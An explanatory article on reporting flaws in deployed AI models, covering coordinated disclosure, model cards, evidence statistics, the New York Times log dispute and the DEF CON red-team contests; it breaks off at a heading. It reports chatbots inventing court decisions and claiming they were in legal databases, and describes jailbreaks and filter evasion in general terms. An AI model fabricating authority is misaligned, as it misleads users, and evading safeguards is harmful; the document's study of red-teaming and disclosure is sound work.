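# Independent Reporting of Flaws in AI Models at Scale

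## What an AI flaw is and how software flaws are reported

In independent flaw reporting, people outside an AI company tell the company, and eventually the public, about faults in a system already in use. These people include security researchers, academics, journalists and ordinary users, and the faults range from leaked personal data to biased or invented answers. Software companies have handled similar reports for about thirty years through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder tells the vendor first and the public later, after allowing time for a fix. AI developers have borrowed parts of CVD but have no settled equivalent. Part of the difficulty is that CVD assumes people can agree on what a fault is, and they often disagree about this with AI models.

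### Vulnerabilities, flaws, hazards and incidents

The basic term in the security profession is "vulnerability". The CVE Program, which keeps the international catalogue of publicly known software vulnerabilities, uses the word only for a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Such a weakness lets an attacker read what should be secret, alter what should stay fixed, or stop the system from working.

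Many complaints about AI do not fit the usual definition of a software vulnerability. A hiring model can mark down applicants from one ethnic group without leaking data, corrupting data or going offline. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) therefore proposed a wider term, "flaw", for unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Intent is the system's stated purpose, audience and expected performance, and scope is its boundaries, including limitations the developer already admits. Both belong in the model card, the document in which a developer states what a model is for and how well it works.

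*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that introduces an open-source form for reporting AI faults, defines a flaw differently. It counts any set of conditions or behaviours that permits "the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. The wording follows *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, the software-security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which describes vulnerabilities as conditions or behaviours that allow breaches of an "explicit or implicit security policy". *FLARE-AI* in effect extends that definition to policies on more than security.

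They also define an incident as a real event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, and a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Their definition of a vulnerability is identical to their definition of a hazard, but safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability". The CVE Program's narrower sense of "vulnerability" is more useful because it involves an attacker, whereas a hazard can hurt people even when nobody is trying to exploit anything.

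The two definitions of "flaw" differ in who sets the standard. Under the documentation test of Cattell and colleagues, the developer sets it. This makes a report checkable, but a developer who promises little will have few flaws. One of their sample scope statements describes a language model with no protections and excludes reports of prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions slipped into the text that a model reads. The policy test of Longpre and colleagues avoids this problem because the policy need not be written down, but people then have to argue about what the unwritten policy was. Their test is also narrower in one respect, since a model that misses a performance target in its documentation without harming anyone fails the documentation test but arguably passes the policy test. It seems best to call behaviour a flaw if it fails either test.

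### Three cases

Suppose an intruder exploits a weakness in a company's server and copies a file of passwords. The weakness is a vulnerability by any definition, and the theft is an incident. The weakness also fails the policy test, because a company doesn't need to write down that strangers may not have its passwords. The documentation test fits less well because a weakness in a server is not model behaviour, although the report template that Cattell and colleagues propose does cover faults in the surrounding infrastructure. If a chatbot with access to the file had printed it on request, both tests would give the same answer. In either case, a single copy of the file is enough to establish the flaw.

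Invented court cases are harder. In 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT. According to the law firm Seyfarth, ChatGPT had even said that the cases could be found in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the standard commercial databases. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news reports about AI harms, and its entry on the case, *Incident 541*, lists the lawyers and their client as the injured parties. The lawyers also had to pay a fine.

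The same thing happened later that year with Google's chatbot Bard. Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's personal lawyer, sent his own attorney citations from Bard, and the attorney put them in a motion to end Cohen's court supervision early. Neumeister (2023) reported in *Former Trump fixer Michael Cohen admits to ‘honest mistake’* that Cohen told the court he had passed them on unwittingly. A judge declined to impose sanctions, according to a news story collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 623*.

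Both events are clearly incidents, but neither involved a vulnerability in the CVE Program's sense, because nobody attacked anything. To decide whether they reveal a flaw, *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) asks whether the lawyers ran into the system's known failure rate or a deeper problem that someone should identify and disclose. Under the documentation test, the answer depends on what OpenAI and Google had told their users. A general warning that a chatbot makes mistakes would cover an occasional wrong date, but it is a stretch to say it covers entire invented court decisions with directions to a database that does not contain them. The policy test is easier to meet, since a user can reasonably expect a research tool not to fabricate legal authority.

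Frequency also matters, because a single brief can prove an incident, but it takes a pattern to prove a flaw. The Cohen entry includes a 2024 news report of a study in which language models gave false legal information 69 to 88 per cent of the time. At that rate, invention was a regular behaviour of the models of the period, and "expected error" is a poor excuse for it. Courts have continued to encounter the problem. In May 2026, Charlotin was still updating *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions involving AI-invented material.

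The third case is a spam filter that lets one unwanted email through. Cattell and colleagues use it to show that a single failure can matter little. Users expect a spam filter to miss some messages, and the vendor's likely response is to add the email to the next round of training data. Even thousands of missed emails might not prompt any other change. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way past the filter, since scheduled retraining may not fix that. Read literally, the policy test would count every spam message in an inbox as a flaw, because each one breaches the policy of keeping spam out. The test needs some threshold to separate a flaw from ordinary error.

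No single threshold suits all systems. Cattell and colleagues describe a range from outputs a developer cannot accept even once to errors that matter only across billions of data points. Between these extremes, the strength of the evidence depends on how many cases were tested and how they were chosen. One of their sample statements of intent gives a malware detector a false-negative rate of 0.1, meaning it misses one malicious file in ten. Suppose a customer tests ten randomly chosen malicious files and the detector misses three. This is weak evidence of a flaw, because a detector that met its stated rate would miss three or more in about 7 per cent of such tests. Thirty misses in a hundred would be very strong evidence, provided the customer had not chosen the files because the detector missed them.

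### How coordinated disclosure works

CVD starts before anyone has found a flaw, when the vendor publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy. The policy sets out which systems outsiders may test, what methods they may use, and where to send the results. The policy and the staff who act on it make up a vulnerability disclosure programme. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, recommends that vendors also promise in the policy not to take legal action against researchers who follow it in good faith. Some vendors add a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports.

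A researcher who finds a weakness sends the vendor a private report, usually with a proof of concept, the smallest demonstration that the weakness is real. CISA suggests that vendors reply within two or three business days and receive reports through a channel separate from customer support, whose staff may overlook a report or disclose it by accident. In the next step, triage, the vendor's analysts check the report, judge how much harm the weakness could do, and rank it against the others in the queue. Many reports fail triage. CERT/CC warns that some are too vague to reproduce and that others describe problems the vendor already knows about.

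If the report proves valid, engineers write a patch or block the attack another way, such as by changing settings. They should also look for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the product and send the fix to the researcher to check that it works.

During this time, called the embargo, the two sides keep the flaw secret. They negotiate how long it lasts, and 90 days is common. Cattell and colleagues cite Google researchers who privately told OpenAI about a flaw in ChatGPT and waited 90 days before publishing. A longer embargo gives engineers more time but does not necessarily make users safer, since attackers may find the same flaw on their own, and each additional party who knows about it makes a leak more likely. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is a strong reason to publish sooner.

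The vulnerability is published in an advisory that lists the affected products and versions, the cause, the severity and the remedy, and credits the researcher if they agree. CISA and its partners advise against the "silent fix", in which a vendor repairs a vulnerability without mentioning it. Customers are far less likely to install an update if they do not know it closes a security hole.

The vulnerability also gets an identifier called a CVE ID (for "Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures"), which, according to the CVE Program, lets different parties know they are discussing the same vulnerability. The program says that more than 400 organisations in 40 countries, including software vendors, can issue these IDs. CVE records then go into the National Vulnerability Database, where the US standards agency NIST adds severity scores and lists of affected products. Since a policy change in 2026,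 NIST has done this promptly only for records that meet set criteria.

A coordinator can step in when a vendor does not respond, when the vendor and reporter are in dispute, or when the same weakness affects many companies' products. CERT/CC has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Its shorter guide reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know what, and when? The case closes when nobody has anything left to do and nobody else needs to be told anything.

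### Who does the looking

Evaluators fall into three groups by their relation to the developer. First-party evaluators are the developer's own staff. Second-party evaluators are outsiders under contract, such as experts hired for red teaming, which means simulating attacks to expose weaknesses. Third-party evaluators are outsiders without a contract. The reporting problem mostly concerns this third group, because no agreement specifies what they may test, whom to tell or what happens next.

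Developers need outsiders to report flaws because billions of people use general-purpose AI and, as Longpre and colleagues point out, developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, least of all in settings they never considered. In Mata's case, opposing counsel pointed out that the decisions did not exist. Outsiders may also know things that an AI company's staff do not, either through their profession or because they belong to a group that a model treats badly. Journalists at ProPublica, for instance, uncovered racial bias in COMPAS, a system that courts used to predict reoffending. Third parties also have no product launch to protect, though Cattell and colleagues note that needing the developer's permission can undermine an evaluator's independence.

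Outsiders are at a disadvantage because a user of a hosted chatbot sees little besides its answers. The developer may be the only party with enough data to confirm that a flaw exists, but it also has the most to lose from confirming it.

### Where AI models strain the process

Triage is the first step that becomes harder when the flaw is in an AI model. An analyst can generally confirm a traditional software bug by reproducing it on a given version of the program. Language models usually choose words with some randomness, so the same prompt may produce a harmful answer once and a harmless one a minute later. A proof of concept therefore shows only that a failure is possible. The analyst has to run the prompt many times and compare the failure rate with the error rate that the developer regards as normal. Cattell and colleagues separate one-off errors, which fall within that rate, from systematic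 errors, which come from faults such as biased training data. The distinction is sound, but both sides can abuse it. A reporter can build a case from unrepresentative examples, and a vendor can dismiss a valid report on statistical grounds that no outsider can check.

Reproducing a fault requires the system to have stayed the same, but hosted models change without notice. Security agencies discourage silent fixes in ordinary software, yet such fixes are close to the norm for hosted models. Users generally cannot see which version they are using, and once the developer has changed the model, the reporter can no longer show that the fault existed. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several model families, versions and modes, and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Developers told them that they need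 these details to fix a problem, but most existing reporting systems collect only the model's name.

AI flaws also take longer to fix, and the fixes are less certain. An engineer can often fix a software bug by changing the faulty code, but a developer may have to retrain a model, alter its architecture or redefine its purpose. Redefining the purpose deserves some suspicion, because under the documentation test a developer could make a flaw no longer count as one by editing the model card. A filter around the model can sometimes block the behaviour sooner, but a flaw that is gone from one version may return in the next. A 90-day embargo suits a software patch but may not suit these fixes.

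Even CVE IDs fit AI flaws badly. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues pointed to two that had been issued for machine-learning systems. One was for a fairly conventional security problem that let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. The other was for a flaw that made it possible to build a copy of a model from the security firm Proofpoint, and its practical danger was much harder to judge. When researchers at Skylight Cyber found a way past the malware detector of another firm, Cylance, they got a published vulnerability note but no CVE ID.

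Some flaws affect models from several developers. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block, may work on models from competing companies. Ordinary software has a similar problem because many products contain the same component, and coordinators have long experience handling it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to their competitors, so whoever finds a flaw has to warn everyone affected. Direct contact between all the parties soon becomes unmanageable. One researcher and five developers would need fifteen lines of communication, but only six if they went through a coordinator. CERT/CC has begun to coordinate reports of AI flaws. Its case-handling platform now accepts reports through FLARE-AI, and its experts arrange disclosure with the affected companies where they think a report warrants it, according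 to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

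## The proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure

A coordinator can send a report to the right companies, but someone still has to decide whether the report proves a flaw. In ordinary software the vendor usually decides, and a researcher who disagrees can only go public and hope for support. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, argued that going public works badly for AI, because the public cannot easily tell a well-founded complaint about bias from a collection of hand-picked examples. They proposed coordinated flaw disclosure (CFD), in which the vendor writes down what its system is for and how well it should work, a reporter submits evidence that the system falls short, and independent experts settle any dispute. Cattell and colleagues published a fuller version in October 2024 that added a rule for uses the vendor had not planned for.

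The draft opens with the lawsuit that the New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for copyright infringement. The newspaper submitted examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. A large newspaper can afford to sue, but Cattell and Ghosh pointed out that smaller victims have little recourse without lawyers or press attention.

### What the vendor writes down

Coordinated flaw disclosure (CFD) judges each AI system against its own model card, whereas the CVE Program applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product. People can usually infer the purpose of ordinary software from its product description. For example, a database is supposed to run the commands it receives, so running one is a vulnerability only if the command bypassed a permissions scheme. Two AI models can take the same inputs and produce the same kinds of output but be intended for quite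 different purposes, so the vendor has to state the intent explicitly.

An intent statement has a mission and as many precise measures as the vendor can supply. One of Cattell and Ghosh's sample missions is for an image generator to produce pictures that are suitable for both workplaces and children and show no demographic bias. The matching measure is that pictures of people in a given career should reflect US demographic rates. Another sample allows a malware detector to flag at most one harmless file in a thousand. This limit applies separately to each customer with more than 100 endpoints (devices such as laptops), so good results for most customers can't offset bad results for one.

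The scope statement lists known weaknesses that the vendor cannot or will not fix within the next year. For example, the malware vendor might exclude packing, which compresses a program and disguises its contents. Customers learn about the weakness, and the vendor doesn't have to process hundreds of reports about it.

The card has to cover the complete system, including any filters around the model. A language model may produce hate speech that a filter stops from reaching users. The vendor can admit the weakness in the model's documentation and still promise in the system's card that users will not see hate speech. If someone then gets hate speech past the filter, they have found a flaw in the system, even though the model behaved as documented.

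### One report from submission to re-test

Suppose a company sells an AI research assistant to lawyers. Its card states that the assistant answers questions about American case law and that at most 1 per cent of its answers cite a decision that does not exist. The scope statement excludes foreign law. A law librarian asks the assistant 200 questions drawn at random from the requests her library received last year, and finds that six of the answers cite invented decisions.

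She submits the questions, the answers the assistant should not have given, and an argument that those answers violate the card. CFD accepts a report with only one example, but the librarian includes all 200 answers to strengthen her case. AI Village, a group Cattell belongs to that runs AI events at the DEF CON hacking conference, later wrote criteria for judging such evidence. Under its *Rubric*, reviewers consider how the reporter sampled and altered the data and how much they collected. They also expect stronger proof from a reporter who contradicts a published evaluation. If the company had already published a test showing a rate below 1 per cent, reviewers would examine the librarian's report more closely.

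At triage, a company analyst checks whether the examples support the claim. If the analyst finds that the six decisions are real cases with misspelt names, the company can reject the report on technical grounds.

A report that passes triage goes to review, where the company compares it with the card. The company can reject the report as out of scope if the questions were about English courts, or as consistent with the intent if the card allowed invented citations in 5 per cent of answers. It can also reject it on statistical grounds, for example because the librarian's questions were much harder than those lawyers normally ask. If the evidence is incomplete, the company can instead ask her for more.

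The librarian can appeal against any of these rejections to a panel of independent adjudicators. If the company insists that her questions were unrepresentative, the panel can ask for its test data, and the panel and the company decide together whether the data are too sensitive to show her. The rejection stands if the data support the company. Otherwise, the panel recognises the flaw and the company has to start working on it. Software security researchers can similarly appeal within the CVE Program and ask for mediation on bug bounty platforms. Cattell and Ghosh thought a vendor should not be the only judge of a report when it may also be the only party able to verify it. They still expected resistance, because vendors that issue their own CVE IDs are used to having more control.

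Once a flaw is officially recognized, the reporting system keeps the librarian's questions and periodically asks the assistant the same questions again. The company can add them to its own tests so that its staff don't have to reproduce the flaw by hand. If a later version starts inventing decisions again, the flaw is reopened. Re-testing is a good way to deal with hosted models that change without notice, but the company could train the assistant on those 200 questions and pass every re-test without improving its other answers. New questions of the same kind would be a safer check.

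### Why a single bad answer proves little

Suppose the librarian had submitted only one invented decision. If the assistant fails in exactly 1 per cent of answers, as documented, a user needs 100 tries on average to see the first failure. The chance of at least one failure in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Anyone patient enough will therefore find a failure in a system that works as its vendor promised. AI Village warned participants in *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* that a vendor could dismiss any single example as statistically irrelevant, since data scientists don't expect a model to be right every time.

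Treating every bad output as a separate flaw would also be impractical. *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* (McGregor, Anoke and Judd, 2024) gives the example of a language model that refuses 99 per cent of the prompts that would otherwise produce toxic text. People use these models so much that the remaining 1 per cent still amounts to billions of toxic outputs. A company that had to disclose each one might file billions of reports about a single underlying cause.

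Six failures in 200 are much better evidence. If the documented rate of 1 per cent is correct, the expected number is two, and the probability of exactly *k* failures is C(200, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from 200. The probabilities for zero to five failures add up to 98.4 per cent, so if the company's claim is true, the chance of six or more is about 1.6 per cent. This differs from the chance that the claim is true, which also depends on how much other evidence supports it.

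The calculation assumes that the questions are representative and that each answer is a separate test. If the librarian had reworded one difficult question 200 times, she might learn little from her six failures about the other questions lawyers ask.

A test of this size can also miss a real flaw. If the assistant invented decisions in 3 per cent of answers, three times the documented rate, the librarian would have only about a 56 per cent chance of seeing six or more failures. A vendor can exploit this by running a small test and announcing that it found nothing. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, 100 tries will produce no failures about 37 per cent of the time.

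### Selection and the need for complete logs

Another reporter might run 20 batches of 200 questions and submit only the worst batch. Even if the company's claim is true, the chance that at least one batch contains six or more failures is 1 − 0.984²⁰, or about 28 per cent. This report would look just like the librarian's, although its evidence is far weaker.

With complete logs of every question and answer, the panel could tell whether the true failure rate is 1 per cent or 3 per cent, because the 4,000 answers should include about 40 failures in the first case and about 120 in the second. At the framework's DEF CON trial, the organisers logged every prompt and output, and McGregor and colleagues credit this with preventing participants from submitting only the failures.

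Even with complete logs, reports can be selective. Suppose 1,000 customers each run one honest batch, and only those who see six or more failures report them. The company would receive about 16 alarming reports about a system that meets its documented rate. The best protection is to test again with a new random batch, which has only a 1.6 per cent chance of being as bad if the system meets that rate. Automatically re-running the original questions gives only part of this protection, because it can expose a streak of bad luck but can't reveal that the reporter chose unusually difficult questions.

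In the New York Times lawsuit, the two sides disagreed about how easily ChatGPT reproduced the newspaper's articles. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the copying a "rare bug" and accused the newspaper of picking its examples from many attempts. In a court filing quoted by Carrier Management (2024), OpenAI put the number of attempts in the tens of thousands. The Times replied that the first few words or sentences of an article had been enough to elicit the rest, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). Both accounts could be accurate. If ten thousand attempts reproduced a thousand articles, they would reveal a serious problem, but if it took that many to extract a single article, the result would be weak evidence of how ChatGPT normally behaves. An outsider could not tell which case was closer to what happened without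 a record of the Times's attempts.

The plaintiffs in turn sought OpenAI's records, and in November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to supply a filtered subset, but the judge held that a complete analysis required the whole sample, and the court later upheld her order, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that, by the plaintiffs' own admission, more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims about ChatGPT's outputs. The objection is reasonable on privacy grounds but weak on statistical ones, because calculating how often a failure occurs also requires the conversations in which it didn't occur.

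Even with a complete sample, people can disagree about what it shows. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That rate, slightly more than one in a million, is for all chats. It does not measure how often ChatGPT continued an article when a user supplied the opening lines, which was the behaviour the Times had described.

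The dates of the sample matter too, because a rate measured after OpenAI installed a filter against such copying would be a poor guide to the model's earlier behaviour. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the filter was installed. The plaintiffs later accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and asked the court to sanction it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. By November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

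### Flaws that need only one example

Some outputs are so harmful that their frequency hardly matters. Google's image classifier once labelled a Black person a gorilla, and Cattell and Ghosh would want such an output disclosed publicly, through a coordinated process, even if it had happened only once. Sexual images of children belong in the same category. They are also an exception to the rule about complete logs, since Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal.

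One verified example is also enough to disprove an absolute promise, such as a vendor's statement that its system never reveals one customer's files to another. A single demonstration can matter if it reveals a repeatable method, as with the spam filter. Cattell and Ghosh mention US Marines who got past an AI model monitoring camera footage by hiding in a large box. A useful report of that flaw would describe the trick, since the vendor can test how often it works.

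Vendors would avoid many disputes by listing in the card any output they consider unacceptable even once. Without that list, a reporter with one shocking example and a vendor with a low average error rate can both claim to be applying the card correctly.

### Vague cards and the common use clause

A vendor can defeat CFD by promising nothing about its model. McGregor, Anoke and Judd observed in 2024 that language models "cannot be flawed" under the framework's definition, because their cards reported properties such as benchmark scores without stating intent and scope. A hospital cannot tell from a score of 92 per cent on a safety test whether the vendor considers the model fit for medical advice, and without such a statement a reporter has no claim to contradict.

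Cattell and Ghosh knew that cards varied widely. They described Meta's card for Llama 2 as extensive and a card from the French company Mistral as too sparse for their process. A short card can be legitimate. Mistral, for example, meant its model to be a component that other developers would adapt and build into their own systems. But vendors still have an incentive to publish less, because a vendor that publishes precise error rates exposes itself to more valid reports than a competitor that publishes none. Cattell and Ghosh named the lack of standard cards as a limitation and called for common standards.

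The standards now in preparation would not solve the problem. The basic model template in NIST's July 2026 draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), makes both "Intended Use" and "Evaluation" optional, and the more detailed default profile only recommends them. A vendor could therefore conform to the basic template without stating the model's purpose. The draft also excludes complete systems, including filters applied to a model's output, because NIST considers documentation at that level less mature, but CFD depends on a description of the complete system. The standard would be voluntary, and the draft may still change.

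The framework addresses the vague card mainly through the common use clause, which lets the panel consider a harm outside the documented scope if many people use the system in the way that causes it. Suppose the librarian finds that a general chatbot invents court decisions. Its card excludes legal research, although lawyers use it for that every day, and the vendor rejects her report as out of scope. If the panel accepts that legal research is a common use, it assesses how severe and widespread the harm is, then asks the vendor about technical constraints. It can recommend treating the report as an ordinary flaw immediately, adding legal research to a future version of the card, or taking interim measures to reduce the harm. It can also decide that the public should know about the problem even though it remains out of scope. The panel then follows up to make sure its decision takes effect.

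Cattell and colleagues also proposed the Common Use Enumeration, a public catalogue of what people do with AI models. Each use would have an identifier, such as CUE-001, a description, the known risks and a history of changes. Vendors could cite the identifiers in their model cards, and a body with members from several interested groups would run the catalogue.

The clause works well for popular uses, because a vendor would gain little by leaving them out of the card. It helps less with rare but dangerous uses. The vendor also holds most of the data on how people use its system, so a reporter may struggle to show that a use is common. Even after the panel admits the report, the card still has no acceptable failure rate for legal research. Someone has to set one before the librarian's six failures in 200 can count as too many.

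McGregor and colleagues suggest a complementary approach called allowlisting, in which customers treat a use as disallowed unless the vendor has approved it. A vague card would then hurt the vendor commercially, because it would leave customers with few approved uses. Most vendors of general-purpose models instead practice denylisting, in which they advertise broad abilities and exclude particular uses once these prove unsafe. McGregor and colleagues think a mixture of both is probably best. Allowlisting alone would not protect people who ignore the list, and it could give a vendor another reason to reject reports about how people actually use its product.

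### Bias, politics and confidential evidence

Precise numbers can also mislead. Suppose a system fails 10 per cent of the time for a group that makes up 5 per cent of its users and 0.5 per cent of the time for everyone else. Its overall failure rate is just under 1 per cent, so the vendor can truthfully claim 1 per cent while one group encounters failures 20 times as often as other users. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* advised people to look for groups hidden within average scores and for groups that existing tests leave out. It gave the Māori as an example, because the documentation did not show whether the model in the trial was toxic towards them.

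An honest vendor can make the same mistake. Cattell and Ghosh imagine a model that an independent auditor certified as unbiased but that later proves biased against a group the auditor did not examine. They would disclose the flaw so that members of the group can protect themselves, give the vendor a chance to fix it, and expect the auditor to test more widely in future. But a flaw report may also rest on a biased sample. A broad view of the model's performance can expose some bad samples, but Cattell and Ghosh concede that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a particular report is legitimate.

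Political speech is harder still because the vendor's aims can conflict. A social media company may promise both to treat political groups equally and to remove harassment. If members of one group break the harassment rule more often, a moderation system that enforces the rule consistently will remove more of that group's posts. People have to agree on what equal treatment means before they can use the numbers to judge whether this is political bias. The panel would face a similar question about a hiring model that slightly misses the demographic split promised in its card. If the card allows no margin of error, any deviation is strictly a violation, but Cattell and Ghosh suggest that the panel might not recognise a deviation within industry norms as one. This is sensible, but it means the panel would no longer judge the model by its card alone.

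These disputes often depend on data that only the vendor has. Letting the panel see the data in private protects trade secrets and can spare both sides a public fight, but the reporter has to trust a decision she cannot check. The panel also has to trust that the vendor has supplied a fair sample. In the New York Times case, nearly two years passed between the start of the lawsuit and an order for the full 20 million chats, even though a court can compel a company to produce evidence. A panel that relied on cooperation would have less leverage, and the proposal does not give vendors a strong reason to cooperate when the data would hurt them.

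Cattell and colleagues expected the panel's workload to be light, since vendors and reporters settle most software cases themselves. They suggested that external experts already expected to audit AI systems could serve on it. The workload estimate may be optimistic. When AI Village's organisers announced the DEF CON trial, they predicted longer reviews and larger backlogs once reports became statistical arguments about a model's intent, and expected both problems to be worse for reports about bias. They acknowledged that both sides could lie with statistics and that the process might be unable to settle some disputes. They did not know how to solve this and hoped the trial would show what went wrong.

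In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell described the framework as the minimum set of changes he thought necessary to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. He said the paper did not discuss the drawbacks of the proposed process, mostly because nobody had tested it. The published version does have a limitations section, but it concentrates on inconsistent model cards, changing datasets and the difficulty of classifying weaknesses across different uses. Experiments were still needed to find out whether vendors would accept an adverse ruling and whether reporters would collect hundreds of examples for a small reward.

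## The public trials at DEF CON

The first trial of coordinated flaw disclosure took place in August 2024 at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, where AI Village offered cash to anyone who could show that a language model did not perform as its model card claimed. AI Village had run a larger event there in 2023, awarding points for getting chatbots to misbehave. That event produced little that developers could use, and the organisers designed the 2024 event with this in mind.

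### The 2023 contest

AI Village ran the first event, the Generative Red Team, with SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each session lasted 50 minutes, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. Participants picked challenges from a board, such as getting a model to make a mathematical error, and did not know whose model they were using. They could score with a single bad conversation if the graders accepted it.

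The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, list 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which graders accepted 2,702, or 42 per cent. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* put the success rate at 76 per cent for faulty mathematics, 61 per cent for false geography and 45 per cent for false legal information. Because participants chose which conversations to submit, these figures do not show how often the chatbots failed in ordinary use.

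The event did show that competing developers would let strangers attack their models in public, which had been in doubt. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, an organiser recalls that a few companies were interested before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but none were afterwards, when embarrassing chatbot answers were widely reported. The companies' engineers understood the idea, but their lawyers and communications staff did not. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel. A small trial with college students, and support from the White House science office, revived the plan. The companies agreed to take part on condition that the models stayed anonymous and that disclosure came six months later, through a process like the one for CVEs. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) presented the event on the White House's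 behalf as the first public assessment of its kind.

In extracts from their findings that appear in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, the organisers also argue that social harms depend on context, and that a large public can supply more of that context than a small team. But a contest for single bad answers makes poor use of such a crowd. AI Village's later announcement, *Generative Red Team 3*, acknowledges that the 2023 format "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws" and that vendors found the results hard to use at scale. Sven Cattell explained in Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) that hackers report the particular answer they obtained, which does not reveal why the model gave it. For the second event, the organisers therefore asked for evidence of systematic failure, following the statistical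 reasoning behind coordinated flaw disclosure.

### How the 2024 event worked

The only target in Generative Red Team 2 (GRT2) was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired with a second model, WildGuard, to screen out harmful requests and answers. The Allen Institute acted as the vendor together with the Digital Safety Research Institute, which assesses OLMo's safety and is part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes. Their staff spent two days on site deciding which reports justified a change to OLMo's documentation, and therefore a payment.

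The event needed a model card with claims that participants could dispute. OLMo's benchmark scores did not show what the model was for, so the organisers wrote a new card that combined the scores with a claim that OLMo was suitable for all common uses of a language model. One participant remembered the card also claiming that the model would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that the organisers included statements they thought people could disprove and deliberately left out others they thought the card should have. At the opening session, the organisers joked that the hackers would fail to find any flaws. McGregor and colleagues, who ran the vendor panel and later wrote up the event, describe the card's claims as intentionally unachievable. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor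 measure of how safe OLMo was.

The panel graded reports on three criteria:

| Criterion | Question in the published rubric | Possible grades |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Does the report describe a violation of the model card? | Low, concern, violation |
| Consistency | Does a published evaluation already cover the case, and do the outputs agree with it? | Inconsistent, consistent, unknown |
| Evidence | Did the reporter build the dataset soundly, and does it support the claim? | Adequate and sound, mixed, inadequate or unsound |

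The best result was a violation, supported by adequate evidence, in an area no evaluation covered. AI Village gave an example from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests on which OLMo had published results. HarmBench's cybercrime category dealt only with hacking, malware and the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. A participant could contradict those results and face closer scrutiny, or test a kind of cybercrime that HarmBench had left out. The people running the event didn't all use the rubric's terms in the same way, which can't have helped first-time participants. McGregor and colleagues explain "consistency" as whether the behaviour violates the documentation, but the published rubric puts that question under "significance".

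Submitting a report involved several pieces of software. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Safety Institute, provided a standard format for prompts, outputs and results. Crucible, a website from the security start-up Dreadnode, let people question OLMo, save and repeat their prompts, and write a report. The report then went to Bugcrowd, a commercial bug bounty platform, where the panel and the participant could exchange comments. People who knew how to program could skip Crucible and send OLMo hundreds of prompts automatically. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), by observers from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes Inspect as the tool everyone used to question the model. But the panel says that most people, including most of those whose reports it accepted, submitted through Crucible.

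Participants who disagreed with the panel could appeal to a body of organisers, and AI Village had announced that independent experts would help with disputes. Volunteers also took the participants' side in discussions with the panel and helped them fix weak reports. McGregor and colleagues describe a lot of negotiation but no formal appeals, so GRT2 provides little evidence about the most contentious part of the framework, in which outsiders can overrule the vendor.

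### Results and a change of rules

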